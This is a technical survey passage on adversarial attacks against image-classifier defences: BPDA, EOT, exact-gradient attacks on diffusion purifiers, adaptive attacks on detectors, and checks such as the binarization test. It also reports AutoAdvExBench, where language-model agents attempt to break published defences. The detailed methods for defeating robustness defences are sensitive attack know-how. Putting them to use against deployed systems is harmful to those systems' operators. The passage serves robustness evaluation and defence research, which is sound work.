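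Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off parts of the network. Its developers had tried only a single gradient step, and averaging ten gradients per step broke it. The developers of random resizing and padding had dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible, but EOT made the model assign every image to the attacker's chosen wrong class. Accuracy was still zero when an attack counted as successful only if the model misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

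PixelDefend and Defense-GAN replace the input with a similar but more typical image, using a generative model trained to produce realistic images. Both do this with a long loop whose gradients vanish or explode. BPDA avoids computing gradients through the loop. Another method, reparameterization, searches only among images that the loop should leave unchanged. Against Defense-GAN, this search always found adversarial examples, at an average ℓ2 distance only 1.46 times that for an undefended classifier. But the actual loop was imperfect and changed these images, so the attack failed. BPDA succeeded 45% of the time, so Defense-GAN is considered only partially broken.

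### Diffusion purification

The idea of cleaning an image before classifying it returned with better generative models. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into images by removing a little noise at a time. DiffPure first adds Gaussian noise n to the input:

$$x_{\text{noisy}}=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\;n$$

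The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. α has to be low enough for the noise to mask the perturbation and high enough to keep the object recognizable. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of the noise is about five times the largest permitted change, 8/255. Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same design without extra training data.

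An attack on DiffPure has to deal with both randomness and a long computation, and it also runs out of memory. Backpropagation normally stores the intermediate results of every denoising step. For a 2 GB diffusion model, five steps can take 25 GB, according to *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025). Nie and colleagues therefore used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation and needs constant memory. But the gradient is accurate only if the numerical solver's error is small.

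*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) instead replaced the many denoising steps with a few long ones that remove the same total noise, and backpropagated through this surrogate. Later studies computed exact gradients by checkpointing, which stores only the image and noise at each step and recomputes the rest during backpropagation. These studies include *ADBM* (2024), *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) and *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026). In the MEFA tests on a similar defence, checkpointing doubled the running time but kept memory use constant.

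The table gives the accuracy of DiffPure on subsets of CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The studies differ in classifier and attack length, so small gaps in accuracy mean little.

| Study | Gradient | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | adjoint | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim | BPDA | 81.5% |
| Lee and Kim | adjoint | 74.4% |
| Lee and Kim | surrogate | 46.8% |
| *ADBM* | exact | 45.8% |
| Du and colleagues | BPDA, average of 50 purifications | 86.1% |
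| Du and colleagues | exact, average of 50 purifications | 41.8% |
| Kassis and colleagues | exact, majority of 10 purifications | 39.5% |
| Kassis and colleagues | exact, all 10 purifications correct | 17.2% |

BPDA, the 2018 remedy, is the weakest attack here. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) suggests that this is because BPDA substitutes the identity function for the defence. That works well for JPEG compression and blurring, which barely change a clean image, but poorly for diffusion purifiers, which change even clean images considerably. BPDA can also hide differences between defences. Lee and Kim tested three versions of GDMP, a purifier that can steer the cleaned image back towards the input. All three kept 74% to 76% accuracy under BPDA. With surrogate gradients, accuracy was 38.4% without steering and 24.1% or 6.9% with it, depending on the similarity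 measure used to steer.

The last two rows of the table come from the same attack and differ only in the counting rule. If a model misclassifies an image after one in five purifications on average, ten purifications all give the right answer only 11% of the time, but a majority vote over the ten is right more than 96% of the time. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that testing a single purification understates the risk, because an attacker may submit the same image repeatedly. The strict rule, which requires every purification to give the right answer, suits a spam filter that allows unlimited attempts, while the majority rule suits a system that purifies each input several times and votes.

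Wang and colleagues also argue that EOT fails when different purifications require conflicting changes, and they designed an attack that concentrates on the vulnerable purifications. Kassis and colleagues reran the attack with corrected gradients, and their results suggest that accurate gradients matter more than the special design. The attack beat the ordinary one by 3 images out of 256 against DiffPure, but did worse against GDMP, leaving 25.4% accuracy instead of 16.8%.

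Even checkpointing can introduce errors. Kassis and colleagues found that rounding could make the backward pass run the diffusion model at slightly different time settings from the forward pass. A more serious error affected tests of MimicDiffusion, which builds an image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. The guidance is a gradient, so the attacker needs its derivative, a second-order term. *TARO* (2026) explains that a default software setting drops this term without warning. When the attack included the term, MimicDiffusion's accuracy fell from the reported 92.67% to 25.78%, measured by majority vote.

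DiffPure keeps roughly 40% to 46% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks with exact gradients, unless a single failed purification counts as a success for the attacker. The best adversarially trained model keeps 75.28%, while an undefended classifier would keep almost nothing. Researchers disagree about where DiffPure's remaining robustness comes from. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) credits randomness that hides the effective attack directions, and finds that the models can't remove the perturbations. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) agrees that randomness masks gradients and that purification moves images farther from the clean originals. But it also finds a gain in robustness with the noise held fixed, because the model maps many different inputs to similar outputs. Robustness from fresh noise is still legitimate under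 the usual threat model, but it protects much less if the attacker can keep trying.

Nie and colleagues also presented DiffPure as protection against unforeseen kinds of attack. Kassis and colleagues tested this with smooth changes spread over neighbouring pixels, limited by LPIPS distance instead of a norm. DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 3%, even with a majority vote over 128 purifications. This undermines the claim about unforeseen attacks, though it doesn't contradict the results at 8/255.

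Evaluations of new purifiers still vary in how accurately they compute gradients. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses BPDA with EOT because exact gradients take too much computation, so its results may greatly overstate robustness. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which tests purifiers on web pages, computes exact gradients through every denoising step and uses BPDA only for JPEG compression. Even with these gradients, a longer attack on 20 pages lowered one purifier's accuracy by another 15 points.

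## How is an attack adapted to a particular defence?

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it is meant to break. Adaptive attacks often use BPDA and EOT, but a weak defence can survive both if the attacker applies them to the wrong component or pursues the wrong goal. By 2020, most researchers who proposed a defence also tried adaptive attacks on it, but many of these attacks were too weak.

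In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen defences from three major machine learning conferences, chosen to cover different ideas. They write that nearly all had come with adaptive tests, although they describe three as having none. They broke all thirteen, at least in part, using only known techniques, and the developers of twelve confirmed the results. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) make a similar case about defences for language models.

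### From reading the code to choosing a loss

Tramèr and colleagues first read each defence's paper and source code for reasons the original test might have failed. They then wrote a loss for the attack, chose an algorithm to optimize it, and revised both after each failed attempt. They started with an attack close to plain gradient descent and added a component only when the simpler version failed, because it is hard to tell why a complicated attack isn't working.

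The table shows results for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks. The budget is about 8/255, except for ensemble diversity, where it is 0.01.

| Defence | How it works | Earlier accuracy | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, adversarially trained | keeps only the largest values in each layer | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | combines networks trained on different yes/no tasks | 57% | under 5% |
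| Ensemble diversity | trains several networks to differ in their wrong answers | 48% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | blends the input with other images | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net, adversarially trained | deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | checks each answer with a detector for that class | 30% | 11% |

The accuracy that remains under attack doesn't always come from the defence. The network used with mixup inference had 42.5% accuracy on its own, so the blending added almost nothing.

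A defence based on error-correcting codes shows how one component can be responsible for apparent robustness. It randomly assigns each class a codeword of zeros and ones, trains one network to predict each digit, and outputs the class whose codeword is closest to the networks' answers. Its developers reported nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any image a uniform grey, so their attack must have been failing.

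Tramèr and colleagues traced the problem to rounding errors in the loss computation, which made the gradients unreliable. A sigmoid function squeezed each network's output into the range from 0 to 1, and the program then applied a logarithm, softmax and another logarithm. The researchers removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm from the attack and replaced cross-entropy with Carlini and Wagner's margin loss, which reduced accuracy from 57% to below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes from five random starting points and counted any misclassification along the way as a success, which reduced accuracy to below 5%.

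The k-winners-take-all defence keeps the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are kept, so the loss jumps, and the gradient at one point is useless even a short distance away. An attacker can't remove this operation because it runs through the whole network. The developers had relied on transfer attacks as their strongest black-box test. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the current image at each of 100 steps. This reduced accuracy from 13.1% to zero for the ordinary network and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

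### A loss that rises only with success

An attack can fail even with a perfect optimizer if its loss measures the wrong thing. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. One attack on asymmetrical adversarial training used a loss without this property. In this defence, an ordinary classifier predicts a class, and a detector trained for that class then accepts or rejects the input.

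The developers' attack first fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among all the wrong classes' detectors. Suppose the classifier now labels an image of a cat as a dog, and the system accepts an image only if its detector score is at least 4. The dog detector gives 1 and the truck detector gives 3. The attack can increase its loss by raising the truck score to 5, but the system still rejects the image because it uses only the dog detector.

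Tramèr and colleagues fixed a target class t in advance. Let z be the classifier's logits and h_t the score of the detector for t. Their attack maximizes

$$L(x',t)=\begin{cases}m_t(x') & \text{if } m_t(x')<\kappa\\ h_t(x') & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad m_t(x')=z_t(x')-\max_{i\ne t}z_i(x')$$

The attack pushes the classifier towards a wrong class t until t leads by a small margin κ, then uses the rest of the budget against the one detector that matters. Running it with each wrong class as t reduced accuracy from 30% to 11%, with the detectors set to reject 5% of unaltered images. In a second version of the defence, which chooses the class from the detectors' scores alone, accuracy fell from 55% to 37%.

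More steps and restarts lowered these figures by only about one point. Since the defence is simple and shows no sign of gradient masking, Tramèr and colleagues think the figures are close to its true robustness. They had expected the defence to resist their attacks.

### Fooling a detector and a classifier together

Detectors flag suspicious inputs so that the system can reject them. An attack on such a system must find an input that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts. Developers often test a detector on examples from standard attacks, but these examples have peculiarities that an attacker can avoid.

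One of the thirteen defences, The Odds are Odd, detects adversarial examples by adding random noise δ to the input and measuring how the logits change. If y is the predicted class and i is another class, the detector computes

$$\bar\Delta_{y,i}(x)=\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[z_i(x+\delta)-z_y(x+\delta)\big]+\big[z_y(x)-z_i(x)\big]$$

and rejects the input if this value is above a threshold for any i. Suppose the predicted class of an ordinary photograph leads by 10 without noise and by 9 with it. The value is then −9 + 10 = 1. PGD tends to produce extreme confidence, so the lead might be 40 without noise and 15 with it, giving 25. An attack that seeks the smallest change stops just past the boundary, where the lead might be only 0.1, and noise might restore the correct class with a lead of 8. The value is then 8.1. A threshold of 5 would catch both attacks.

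An adversarial example with ordinary confidence and ordinary resistance to noise would pass. To make one, Tramèr and colleagues chose an unaltered image x_t of another class and used PGD to minimize

$$\|z(x')-z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

so that the altered image would produce the same logits as the ordinary one. The developers had reported detecting 71.4% of attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The new attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of its examples with one kind of noise and 10% with ten kinds. When the attack also averaged this loss over the noise, the detector caught none. The developers had tried averaging too, but with the standard loss, which still produced examples with abnormally high confidence.

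The same idea also defeated a detector attached to a generative classifier on CIFAR-10. The classifier and the detector both computed their outputs from the internal features of one pretrained network, so copying the features of an image from another class fooled both every time. Tramèr and colleagues doubt that copying logits would work as well against an adversarially trained classifier, because its internal values are harder to change with small perturbations.

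Another of the thirteen, Turning a Weakness into a Strength, was designed to catch both extremes. It rejects an input if noise changes the prediction too much, or if an attack started from that input needs too many steps to change the label. Its developers tested it with a loss made of four competing terms. Tramèr and colleagues used a simpler method:

1. Run PGD to create a very confident adversarial example.
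2. Move to the midpoint of the line between this example and the original image.
3. If the point resists noise but is too far from the boundary, move towards the original. If it is close to the boundary but noise changes the answer, move back.
4. Halve the interval each time until the point passes both checks, and start again with a new example if it fails both.

This reduced accuracy to zero on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the examples.

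One defence in the study protects speech recognition by transcribing part of a recording separately and comparing the result with the same part of the full transcript. The attackers optimized both transcripts together for three lengths of the partial recording, and fooled the system every time. The median of the largest change to each recording was 46 on a scale of 65,536 values, compared with 41 for an undefended system.

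### Ensemble everything everywhere

A later case shows how each correction to an attack contributes to the final result. In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere" and reported 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. The defence seemed more credible than most because, when they started from a blank image and attacked without a distance limit, the attack drew recognizable features of the target class. Adversarially trained networks behave the same way, which suggested that the defence's gradients were meaningful.

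The defence makes several copies of the input at different resolutions, adds random noise, and applies small random shifts and colour changes. One network processes all the copies together. Small linear classifiers attached to several of its layers each produce a score for every class, and a step called CrossMax combines the scores as follows:

1. In each layer, subtract the highest score from all the scores.
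2. For each class, subtract its highest remaining score across the layers.
3. For each class, return the k-th highest result. The released code uses k = 3.

Suppose there are three layers, k is 2, and an attacker has fooled only the third layer into seeing a dog.

| Layer | Original scores (cat, dog, truck) | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5, 3, 1 | 0, −2, −4 | 0, −2, 0 |
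| Second | 6, 5, 0 | 0, −1, −6 | 0, −1, −2 |
| Third | 1, 9, 0 | −8, 0, −9 | −8, 0, −5 |

The second-highest results are 0 for cat, −1 for dog and −2 for truck, so the answer is cat. Averaging the original scores would have given dog, with 5.7 against 4 for cat. CrossMax therefore stops one fooled layer from deciding the answer. But it also hides information from an attacker, because small changes to the first layer's scores don't affect the final scores for cat or dog, and so the gradients of those final scores contain no information about that layer. The layers that determine the final scores can also change suddenly when the order of the scores changes.

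In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its official code and attacked it with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table gives their corrected results, because a bug in the first version allowed perturbations larger than the budget.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
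| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + transfer from a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + averaging over randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + further tuning | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The long PGD attack probably did better than AutoAttack because its many steps partly cancelled out the noise in individual gradients. But it still had to follow gradients through CrossMax, so Zhang and colleagues made a copy of the defence with a simple average in place of CrossMax, attacked the copy, and tried the resulting images on the real defence. The images transferred well because the two models were otherwise identical. This step made the largest difference on CIFAR-10.

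Next, they used EOT so that a step no longer depended on one choice of noise and colour shifts. Finally, they increased the number of random draws per step to as many as 100, used up to 400 steps, and replaced cross-entropy with a margin loss, which works better when logits are very large.

A second attack, developed independently, used a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It first allowed perturbations up to three times the permitted size, to find promising directions, and then gradually reduced them to the limit. It lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 13.8%. Accuracy is 10.9% if an image counts as broken when either attack succeeds.

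These figures come from only 100 test images, each tested over ten runs because the defence is randomized. A measured accuracy of 11.3% on that sample is consistent with about 6% to 19% on the full test set. Even 19% is far below the 61.8% measured with AutoAttack, so the main result holds. The successful attack also shows that recognizable perturbations are poor evidence of robustness. Zhang and colleagues note that ME-Net also had interpretable gradients but low robustness.

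### Can a program find the right attack?

Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. They reason informally that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. AutoAttack, for instance, only partly broke two of the thirteen defences that their own attacks broke completely, and it can't be applied directly to detectors. But this argument covers only fixed attacks, not a program that examines the defence and changes its attack accordingly, which is closer to what a researcher does.

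Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, built such a program by splitting known adaptive attacks into reusable parts. The parts include eight attack algorithms, a range of loss functions, and changes that make a network easier to attack. The search has two stages:

1. Run a standard attack while applying BPDA to each suitable component, or removing the component altogether. Keep the version of the network that is easiest to attack.
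2. Try combinations of algorithms, losses and settings on a small sample of images. Keep the best quarter, double the sample and repeat until one attack remains. Then search for another attack that works on the images the first one missed.

The program generates adversarial examples on the simplified network but counts only those that also fool the original. It found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on ten of the 24 defences tested, and did about as well or slightly better on the rest.

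The program's main limitation is its list of parts. For example, it can remove a component only if the component's output has the same dimensions as its input. CrossMax turns several lists of scores into one, so the program couldn't have removed it. A person would have had to add the option of replacing CrossMax with an average.

A language model can write new code instead of choosing from a list. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models can break published defences without human help. The researchers started with 612,495 research papers and used a simple text classifier to select just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples. GPT-4o reduced these to 1,652 possible defence papers. The researchers then chose 211 that had public code and differed enough from each other. They got the code running for 46, which gave 51 implementations. They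 added 24 defences from a self-study course, rewritten to be easy to analyse.

An agent, meaning a language model that can run programs and act on the results, receives the defence's code, a working example of how to run it, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. It must return altered versions of the images. Carlini and colleagues suggest counting an attack as successful if it reduces accuracy to less than half the clean accuracy. This criterion is fairly easy to meet. The transfer step alone would have met it against "Ensemble everything everywhere", where it reduced accuracy from 88.9% on clean images to 32.6%.

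In the March 2025 preprint, Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 course exercises (75%), while Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13 (54%). Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on real defences, breaking 11 of 51 (about 21%). The preprint gives three inconsistent figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on real defences: 13%, 6 of 51 and 9 of 51.

The agents worked through four stages, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results show where real defences stopped it:

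| Stage | Real defences completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model on an image | 31 |
| Compute a gradient through it | 22 |
| Make a successful FGSM attack | 13 |
| Make a successful PGD attack | 11 |

Most failures came from handling unfamiliar code, before the agent could attack anything. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. Other failures came from the gradients. One agent bypassed a non-differentiable component with a gradient based on the sum of the pixel values, which gave no useful direction. When the agents had a usable PGD attack but the gradient was misleading, they never correctly identified a fix.

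The version of *AutoAdvExBench* presented at the ICML conference later in 2025 reports better results. A combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real defences. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke nearly as many exercises (75%) but less than half as many real defences (13%).

These results date from 2025. Language models have since become much better at programming, so the figures probably understate what agents can do now. The figures also don't measure how often an agent finds the strongest possible attack, because an agent can pass the benchmark's test with an attack that still makes a defence look far more robust than it is.

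### Recent defences against query attacks

Developers of defences still have to design their own adaptive tests, and recent work on query-based attacks shows how difficult this is. The attacker sees only the model's scores, and the defence alters these scores without changing the predicted label. Square Attack keeps only changes to the input that reduce the correct class's lead, so a defence can mislead it by reporting a false lead.

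A defence called AAA divides the possible leads into intervals of length τ and reverses the order within each one. If τ is 6, it reports a true lead of 4 as 2 and a true lead of 2 as 4, so real progress looks like a setback. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) broke AAA with a simple change to Square Attack. When the search stalls, it starts keeping changes that increase the reported lead, and it switches back the next time it stalls.

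They then proposed their own defence, DLD, which makes the reported lead rise with the true lead in some narrow bands and fall in others. They tested it on 1,000 ImageNet images that the undefended model classified correctly, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and 2,500 queries per image. The table gives the accuracy of one network, WideResNet-50. AAA-sine is a version of AAA meant to resist attackers who reverse direction.

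| Version of Square Attack | No defence | AAA-linear | AAA-sine | DLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.6% | 73.4% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| Reverses direction when stuck | 5.9% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 71.9% |
| Sometimes accepts a worse image | 36.4% | 70.8% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Accepts worse images less often over time | 58.1% | 61.9% | 55.9% | 60.9% |

The attack that left DLD with 60.9% accuracy is weak, since it left even the undefended network with 58.1%. We can therefore learn little about the defence from the 60.9% figure, which Fu and colleagues regard as DLD's worst-case accuracy.

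The formula for DLD also suggests a much stronger attack. Let b be the start of the interval that contains the true lead, and r the distance from b to the true lead. The defence reports either

$$b+h\tau+(1-h)r\qquad\text{or}\qquad b+h\tau-hr$$

with τ = 6 and h = 0.3 in the experiments. For r > 0, the first value is always above b + 1.8 and the second always below it, while both stay within the same interval. An attacker who knows τ and h can therefore tell which formula the defence used and solve for r. For a true lead of 4, the defence reports 4.6 or 0.6. The attacker computes (4.6 − 1.8)/0.7 = 4 in the first case and (1.8 − 0.6)/0.3 = 4 in the second. With the true lead restored, Square Attack should work as well as it does on the undefended network, where it left 1.6% accuracy. Keeping τ and h secret might delay the attacker, but the pattern of jumps in the reported scores would probably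 reveal them.

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that calculates scores for each query that should point an attacker away from the true gradient. It keeps the same top label and limits the total change to the probabilities. On ImageNet with a vision transformer, a network design borrowed from language models, the defence reduced the success rate of the ℓ∞ version of Square Attack from 97.9% to 33.8%, with at most 1,000 queries per image.

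They then tried two adaptive versions of Square Attack. One averaged the scores over ten queries and succeeded on 24.0% of the images. The other reversed direction when progress stalled and succeeded on 30.1%. The paper doesn't state which norm these attacks used. If it was ℓ∞, both did worse than the ordinary attack. Tramèr and colleagues treat a similar result for mixup inference as a warning sign, since an attack adapted to a defence should almost always do better than one that ignores it. Averaging was also the wrong adaptation because the defence isn't random, so ten identical queries return the same answer and only use up the attacker's query budget.

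Both defences also leave the predicted label unchanged, so they offer no protection against attacks that use only labels, such as the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJumpAttack. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this for DLD. Label-only attacks usually need more queries than attacks that use scores, so altering the scores may still make an attack harder.

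## How can one check that an attack was strong enough?

The "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence kept 61.8% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 11.3% under an attack designed for that defence. An evaluator can often discover that an attack is inadequate before anyone builds a better one, either by looking for results that a working attack could not produce or by testing the attack on a problem with a known answer.

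### Results that a working attack cannot produce

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published a checklist of tests. Each test would have exposed the flaw in several evaluations they knew of, and most follow from simple logic.

To check whether an attack has converged, the evaluator doubles the number of steps. If accuracy falls, the attack had not converged. At a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, white-box attacks usually converge within 100 or at most 1,000 steps. Black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries, and one white-box evaluation needed a million gradient steps. Testing a defense with 1,000 steps is fair, since almost any real attacker who can run 100 steps can also run 1,000.

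By the 2019 test, if accuracy keeps falling as the number of attack steps rises, the attack has not converged and even the lowest accuracy reported is probably too high. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports such a fall for a new randomized defence under PGD, but presents it as reassuring because longer attacks continue to find adversarial examples.

An attack that succeeds less often at a larger budget is faulty, because every perturbation allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn every image the same grey. A deterministic classifier gives them all the same answer, so with ten equally common classes its accuracy can't exceed 10%. With no limit on the budget, the attack should succeed every time. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask researchers to extend the robustness curve to the budget at which accuracy reaches zero.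 Some datasets limit robustness further. The median ℓ2 distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar image with a different label is below 9, so no defence can have a larger median distance to the nearest error.

Other tests compare attackers with different abilities. White-box attacks should beat black-box ones, PGD should beat FGSM, and both PGD and FGSM should beat random noise. If Square Attack finds errors that PGD misses, the defence is probably masking its gradients.

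Carlini and colleagues recommend making these comparisons image by image, because averages can hide a failure. Suppose a model classifies all of 100 test images correctly, PGD fools it on 60 of them and Square Attack on 45. PGD looks stronger, but if it failed on 15 of the 45, the model's robust accuracy is at most 25%, not 40%. In general, an image counts as robust only if every attack fails on it:

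$$\rho(\varepsilon)\le\frac1n\sum_{(x,y)}\min_{a\in A}\mathbf 1\big[f(a(x))=y\big]$$

Here A is the set of attacks, a(x) is the image that attack a returns, and the indicator is 1 if the model still gives the correct label.

If a black-box attack does worse than PGD, that is only weak evidence that PGD was strong enough. Randomness in a defence often disrupts gradient-free attacks too, and a defence that hides or rounds its scores can stop any attack that relies on them. The randomized defence in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* kept 81.81% accuracy under Square Attack, compared with 86.81% on clean images. This is weak evidence of robustness because the randomness may have disrupted the attack. A better check for such a defence is to hold its random choices constant and rerun the attack. If the attack still fails, randomness isn't what stops it, and the attack probably needs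 repair.

Carlini and colleagues warn that their tests are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a sound evaluation. They expect that some completely ineffective defences would pass all of them. Some of the strongest defences of the time, including Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained networks, did not meet every item. Most of the tests compare one attack result with another, so they can miss a problem that affects all the attacks in the same way.

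### Planting an adversarial example

An evaluator can avoid this problem by comparing the distance an attack finds with the exact distance to the nearest error. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) did so using MIPVerify, a program that computes the exact distance. The distances found by a strong pool of attacks were on average 4.09% too long on MNIST and 2.21% too long on CIFAR-10, so good attacks can come very close to the correct value. But exact computation is feasible only for fairly small networks, and success on these doesn't show that the same attacks work on an unusual defence. Rankings of attacks on standard models, such as the one in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), don't show this either.

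Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, instead modify the defence itself so that an adversarial example certainly exists. Their binarization test works as follows for each test image:

1. Choose many random points well inside the perturbation budget, usually 999, and one point at its very edge.
2. Run the original image and all these points through the defended network, and record the output of the layer before the last.
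3. Replace the last layer with a new one that has only two classes. Train it to put the original image and the inner points in class 0 and the edge point in class 1. Skip the image if the new layer can't separate them perfectly.
4. Run the original attack, with its original settings, on the modified network. It succeeds if it finds any point within the budget that the network puts in class 1.
5. As a control, try about as many random points as the attack used queries.

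The edge point is an adversarial example by construction, so an attack that finds no adversarial example is too weak. The attack's test score is the share of images on which it succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 0.95. The test replaces only the last layer, so anything in the earlier layers that obstructs the attack still does. The researchers also scale the new layer to keep its logits in the original range, because very large or small logits can themselves make an attack fail.

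The test is too easy if random points succeed nearly as often as the attack, because a high score then doesn't show that the attack is strong. Zimmermann and colleagues make the test harder by moving the decision boundary closer to the edge point, which leaves a smaller region for the attack to find. They recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time, then comparing the attack's score with that of the random control. One defence had 32.3% accuracy under its developers' PGD attack, 8.2% under a PGD variant that adjusts its own step size, and 0.7% under FAB. As the test became harder, the scores of both PGD attacks fell, while FAB still succeeded every time.

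When a defense uses a detector, an attack has to pass two versions of the test. In the regular version, the planted example must be one that the detector accepts. An attack that ignores the detector could pass this version if the detector rarely rejects anything near the image. The inverted version therefore requires the attack to find an example that the detector rejects.

Zimmermann and colleagues tried the test on 13 published defences whose developers had overestimated their robustness, using 512 CIFAR-10 images. The original attacks on eleven of them failed. Nobody had broken two of these eleven before, so the test led to new results:

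- One attack scored 0.04. Its code let the network's normalization layers keep changing during the attack. Freezing them and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 gave a perfect score and reduced the defence's accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.
- The other attack targeted only the classifier and ignored the detector, and it scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. A new attack that also imitated the internal features of an ordinary image scored 0.99 and reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

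The researchers count the two flawed evaluations that passed the binarization test as false positives. In one, the attack worked properly, but the developers had told it to move away from the model's predicted label instead of the true one, so it sometimes corrected the mistake on images that the model already got wrong. The test can't detect this error because the modified network always classifies the original image correctly. In the other, random points succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy.

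An attack with a low score can still be useful. Four of the stronger attacks that broke these defences failed the test, which suggests that even better attacks exist. All 13 original evaluations were flawed, so the study couldn't measure how often the test would reject a sound one.

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluation of the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), the first version of their study. The evaluation found the planted example only 60% of the time. They also plotted the loss over a plane through an image, with one axis pointing towards an adversarial example and the other in a random perpendicular direction. The surface was full of spikes. Fixing the random choices made it much smoother, so randomness was an important cause, but a large local minimum remained. Both checks showed that the 61.8% accuracy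 under AutoAttack was unreliable, though neither could predict how far a better attack would lower it.

### Finding the fault in an attack

The binarization test can show that an attack is too weak, but not why. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) describes six signs that an attack has gone wrong and suggests a repair for each.

| Fault | Sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|
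| Missing gradient | The gradient is zero or the program reports an error | Use BPDA |
| Noisy gradient | Tiny random changes to the image alter the loss by at least 10% on average | Average the loss with EOT |
| Discarded success | The attack passes through an adversarial example but returns a later image that isn't one | Return the best image found |
| Unfinished search | The best loss still improves by at least 1% of its total range in the last ten steps | Use more or larger steps |
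| Attack on a stand-in | The image fools a simplified model but not the real defence | Include every part of the defence in the attack |
| Dead end | The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation | Change the loss |

The evaluator first checks the gradients on a few images, because the rest of the attack is useless if the gradients are bad. After the attack, the evaluator looks for the other faults, repairs them and repeats the attack on the affected images. Using BPDA and adding attack steps are easy, but someone still has to design a suitable loss by hand.

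PGD can reach an adversarial example and then move off it, so an implementation that returns only the last image can discard a successful attack. Pintor and colleagues found this error in four widely used libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks.

The table shows the results of the repairs on 100 test images per defence. The last defence adds an extra class for suspicious inputs.

| Defence | Main repairs | Original accuracy | Accuracy after repairs |
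|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | compute the loss from the logits | 95% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | average the loss, keep the best image, take more steps | 67% | 9% |
| Input transformations | average the loss, keep the best image, take more steps | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | 100 steps instead of 10 | 48% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (one detector) | more steps, rescaled gradients | 77% | 1% |
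| JPEG compression | BPDA, more confident adversarial examples | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | more steps, a loss that avoids the extra class | 75% | 3% |

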